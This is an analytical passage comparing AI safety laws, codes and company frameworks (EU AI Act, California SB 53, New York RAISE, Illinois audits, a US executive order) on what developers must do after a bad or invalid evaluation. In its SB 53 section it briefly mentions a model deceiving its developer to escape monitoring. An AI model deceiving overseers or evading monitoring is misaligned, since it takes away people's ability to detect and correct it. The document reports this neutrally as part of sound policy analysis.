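Campbell, who wrote about trapped administrators, also warned in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more people will distort it. Distortion is most likely when the people being judged can influence the measure, and when cheating is easier than improving. Surgeons can turn away the sickest patients, evaluators under IMPACT could rate teachers generously, and laboratory staff can take extra care with a test sample. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which runs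 the city's crime laboratory independently of the police, has slipped invented cases into its examiners' ordinary work so they can't save their best efforts for the test.

Defensiveness does less harm when the defensive person no longer makes the decision. Cardiologists who believed in encainide could keep believing in it, but the trial still stopped giving it to patients. A rule that requires an organization to respond to a finding is the most vulnerable to defensiveness, because the people the finding criticizes usually write the response.

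## What AI laws and company policies require after a bad evaluation

Several laws now require the largest AI developers to publish safety policies, and most of them let a developer write its own standards and judge its own results. An evaluation can show that a model is unsafe, or someone can show that the evaluation itself was invalid. A rule for either case has to specify who must act, by when, and who outside the company can check.

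### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. These developers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The European Commission calls the code voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

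The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers dangerous models. A company that has signed the Code may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". If it doesn't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, reduce the risk and assess the model again. The company chooses the criteria and makes the decision, but it must define measurable risk levels and justify its decision to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in a report due by the day of release. The AI Office can allow 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

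The Code also requires a company to make sure that its evaluations are free of methodological flaws (internal validity) and that their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test (external validity). It says companies can show this by, among other things, using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. It does not name construct validity, but a test that measures the wrong quality would usually be a poor guide to behavior outside the test.

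Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company must update its report on a model if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. It must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to write the update. The Code also requires a new report every six months on each of a company's most capable models, unless the model's abilities and behavior have stayed the same. A developer whose test has just been discredited therefore has no fixed deadline if its model is unchanged. The developer also decides whether the evidence against its test is serious enough to require an update, and the staff who built the test may be the least willing to conclude that it is.

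The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is about as safe as an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of dangerous abilities. A benchmark that rejects correct answers, as SWE-bench Verified sometimes did, could make the new model look less capable than it is and help it meet this condition.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the website GPAI Safeguards. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few people. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

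### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

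SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing a model that did badly in an evaluation. If a company's framework promises to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But a company that promises less has less to comply with, which gives companies an incentive to promise less. Managers at the Global Environment Facility have the same incentive.

A company can also move the threshold, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a test on March 1 shows that a model is over the threshold. The company raises the threshold on March 2 and releases the model on March 3. The text doesn't appear to prevent this if the company summarizes its assessments at release and publishes the change and its justification by April 1.

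Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a bad test result does not usually count as one. The term covers actual harm, and also a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is where a careful developer would be most likely to find it.

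SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer that has convinced itself of a flattering interpretation of the evidence is therefore protected only if that interpretation is also reasonable.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies fully covered, and far less for the largest. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general. They can also complain anonymously inside the company, which must update them monthly on its response and inform its directors every quarter. This requirement resembles a duty to respond, but it applies only when an employee alleges a violation or a serious danger to the public.

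An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

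New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, mostly follows California's law and has no such ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, but the statement lists the developer's owners and contacts and contains no safety results.

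New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and that the attorney general had set up an enforcement unit. A new state office can also write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the duties could become more specific.

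### Federal access before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a way for developers to show the government their models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it to a mandatory Biden-era rule that Trump had revoked. The law firm Pillsbury says the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

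Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The benchmarks are classified, so outside researchers can't check whether they are valid. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) says the framework was due by August 1. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

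The government has still stopped models by other means. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice. Export controls can stop a model quickly, but a developer can't tell from a voluntary order which test result would lead the government to use them.

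The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is weaker still. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and the United States did not.

### The companies' own policies

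OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before any law required them. California's law now requires the companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording matters more than it did. All three frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and their rules on biological and chemical weapons are typical.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
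|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make such weapons | The model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | The model could help attackers with modest resources cause severe harm |
| Required step | Keep strong safeguards and publish regular reports on the remaining risk | Put sufficient safeguards in place before release | Write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable, before release |
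| Who decides | Senior executives, with oversight from the board | Executives, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse them | An internal governance body |
| How the rule can loosen | The board approves changes after consulting a trust that elects some directors | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Google may make its own compliance depend on what other developers do |

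At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework provided for closer investigations to check its automated test results. It also required the company to announce any loosening, confirm that the risks had really changed and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it didn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

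The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that a pause by one developer could leave less careful developers in the lead, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

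That last reason is a problem for any policy built on thresholds. When a result is ambiguous, people who want to release a model can reasonably read it as reassuring, and a company under competitive pressure will often want to release. Anthropic changed its rule openly and gave its reasons, unlike a manager who quietly lowers a target. Those reasons were mostly about competition and the limits of testing, so they offer little support for the self-image explanation. As a safeguard, the company also added a requirement that outside experts review its risk reports in some circumstances and publish their conclusions.

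### Outside evaluators and auditors

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. Taxpayer funding makes them financially independent of developers, but they rely on voluntary agreements for access and can't order a company to change anything. The European Commission also had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It confirmed an agreement on June 1, 2026, nearly two months after the model's April launch.

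METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers using AI, also evaluates new models without charging their developers, but it depends on those developers for access and information. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required approval of the text, which makes it hard for readers to know what an evaluator would have written without that requirement.

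The EU's Code gives evaluators a stronger position. Companies must include outside testers who don't depend on them financially, unless the model qualifies for an exemption or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only a few days. After release, companies must give other independent evaluators free access, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

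A company's report to the AI Office must include any available reports by the outsiders who tested the model before release, and explain whether and how they influenced its decision. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring the kind of reply that the US Secretary of Transportation must give the NTSB. But the company doesn't have to respond to each finding, and the public may see only a summary.

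Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any deviations and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The audit rules in that text do not require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

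The audits also have a narrow purpose. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes them as checks on whether companies meet their own standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had run every test it promised, even if the tests were worthless.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors in the same way. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits require more judgment than measuring pollution, which probably makes independent payment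 more important.

### The case against stricter duties

Many safety tests are too inaccurate to be the only basis for a release decision. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also fails 10 percent of safe ones. It would stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70 percent of the models it stopped would be safe. Stopping four dangerous models may be worth a short delay to ten safe ones, but people would also have an official reason to trust the dangerous model that passed.

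A law can also set a measure that goes out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is one example. The Code's drafters expected their safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. California tries to limit this danger by having a state department review its law's definitions every year.

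Stricter rules would also cost money and slow down useful products. The White House has said that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. An audit's direct cost should be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so delay is the more serious concern. Developers may also test less thoroughly if a bad result automatically blocks a release, because they would have the same reason as Campbell's trapped administrators to avoid an honest evaluation.

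These are good arguments against writing a particular benchmark score into law. They are weaker against requiring developers to defend their tests or answer their critics by a deadline, because neither requirement depends on today's tests being sound. A developer that had to reply to evidence against its benchmark could keep using the benchmark, but would have to explain why in a form others could check.

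### Comparing the requirements

Only the EU's Code calls for developers to show that their evaluation methods are valid, and it binds only the companies that choose to follow it. No law, code or company policy sets a fixed deadline for responding to an outsider's evidence that a test is invalid.

| Instrument | Disclosure | Reasoned reply | Power to stop a release | Evidence that tests are valid |
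|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Full report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | The company justifies its decision and explains the influence of outside evaluators | Yes, by the company's own criteria or the Commission's order | Required under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and summary of results | Only for changes to the framework | Only if the company's framework promises it | Not required |
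| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Only for changes to the framework | As in California, or if the company has not registered | Not required |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Redacted audit report | None to the auditor | No | Not required |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Voluntary access for the government | None | Not under the order, though the government has used export controls | Not required |
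| Paris Call | Warnings about serious incidents | None | No | Not required |
| Company frameworks | Varies by company | Mostly internal | Yes, if the company's leaders apply the rule | Companies judge their own tests |
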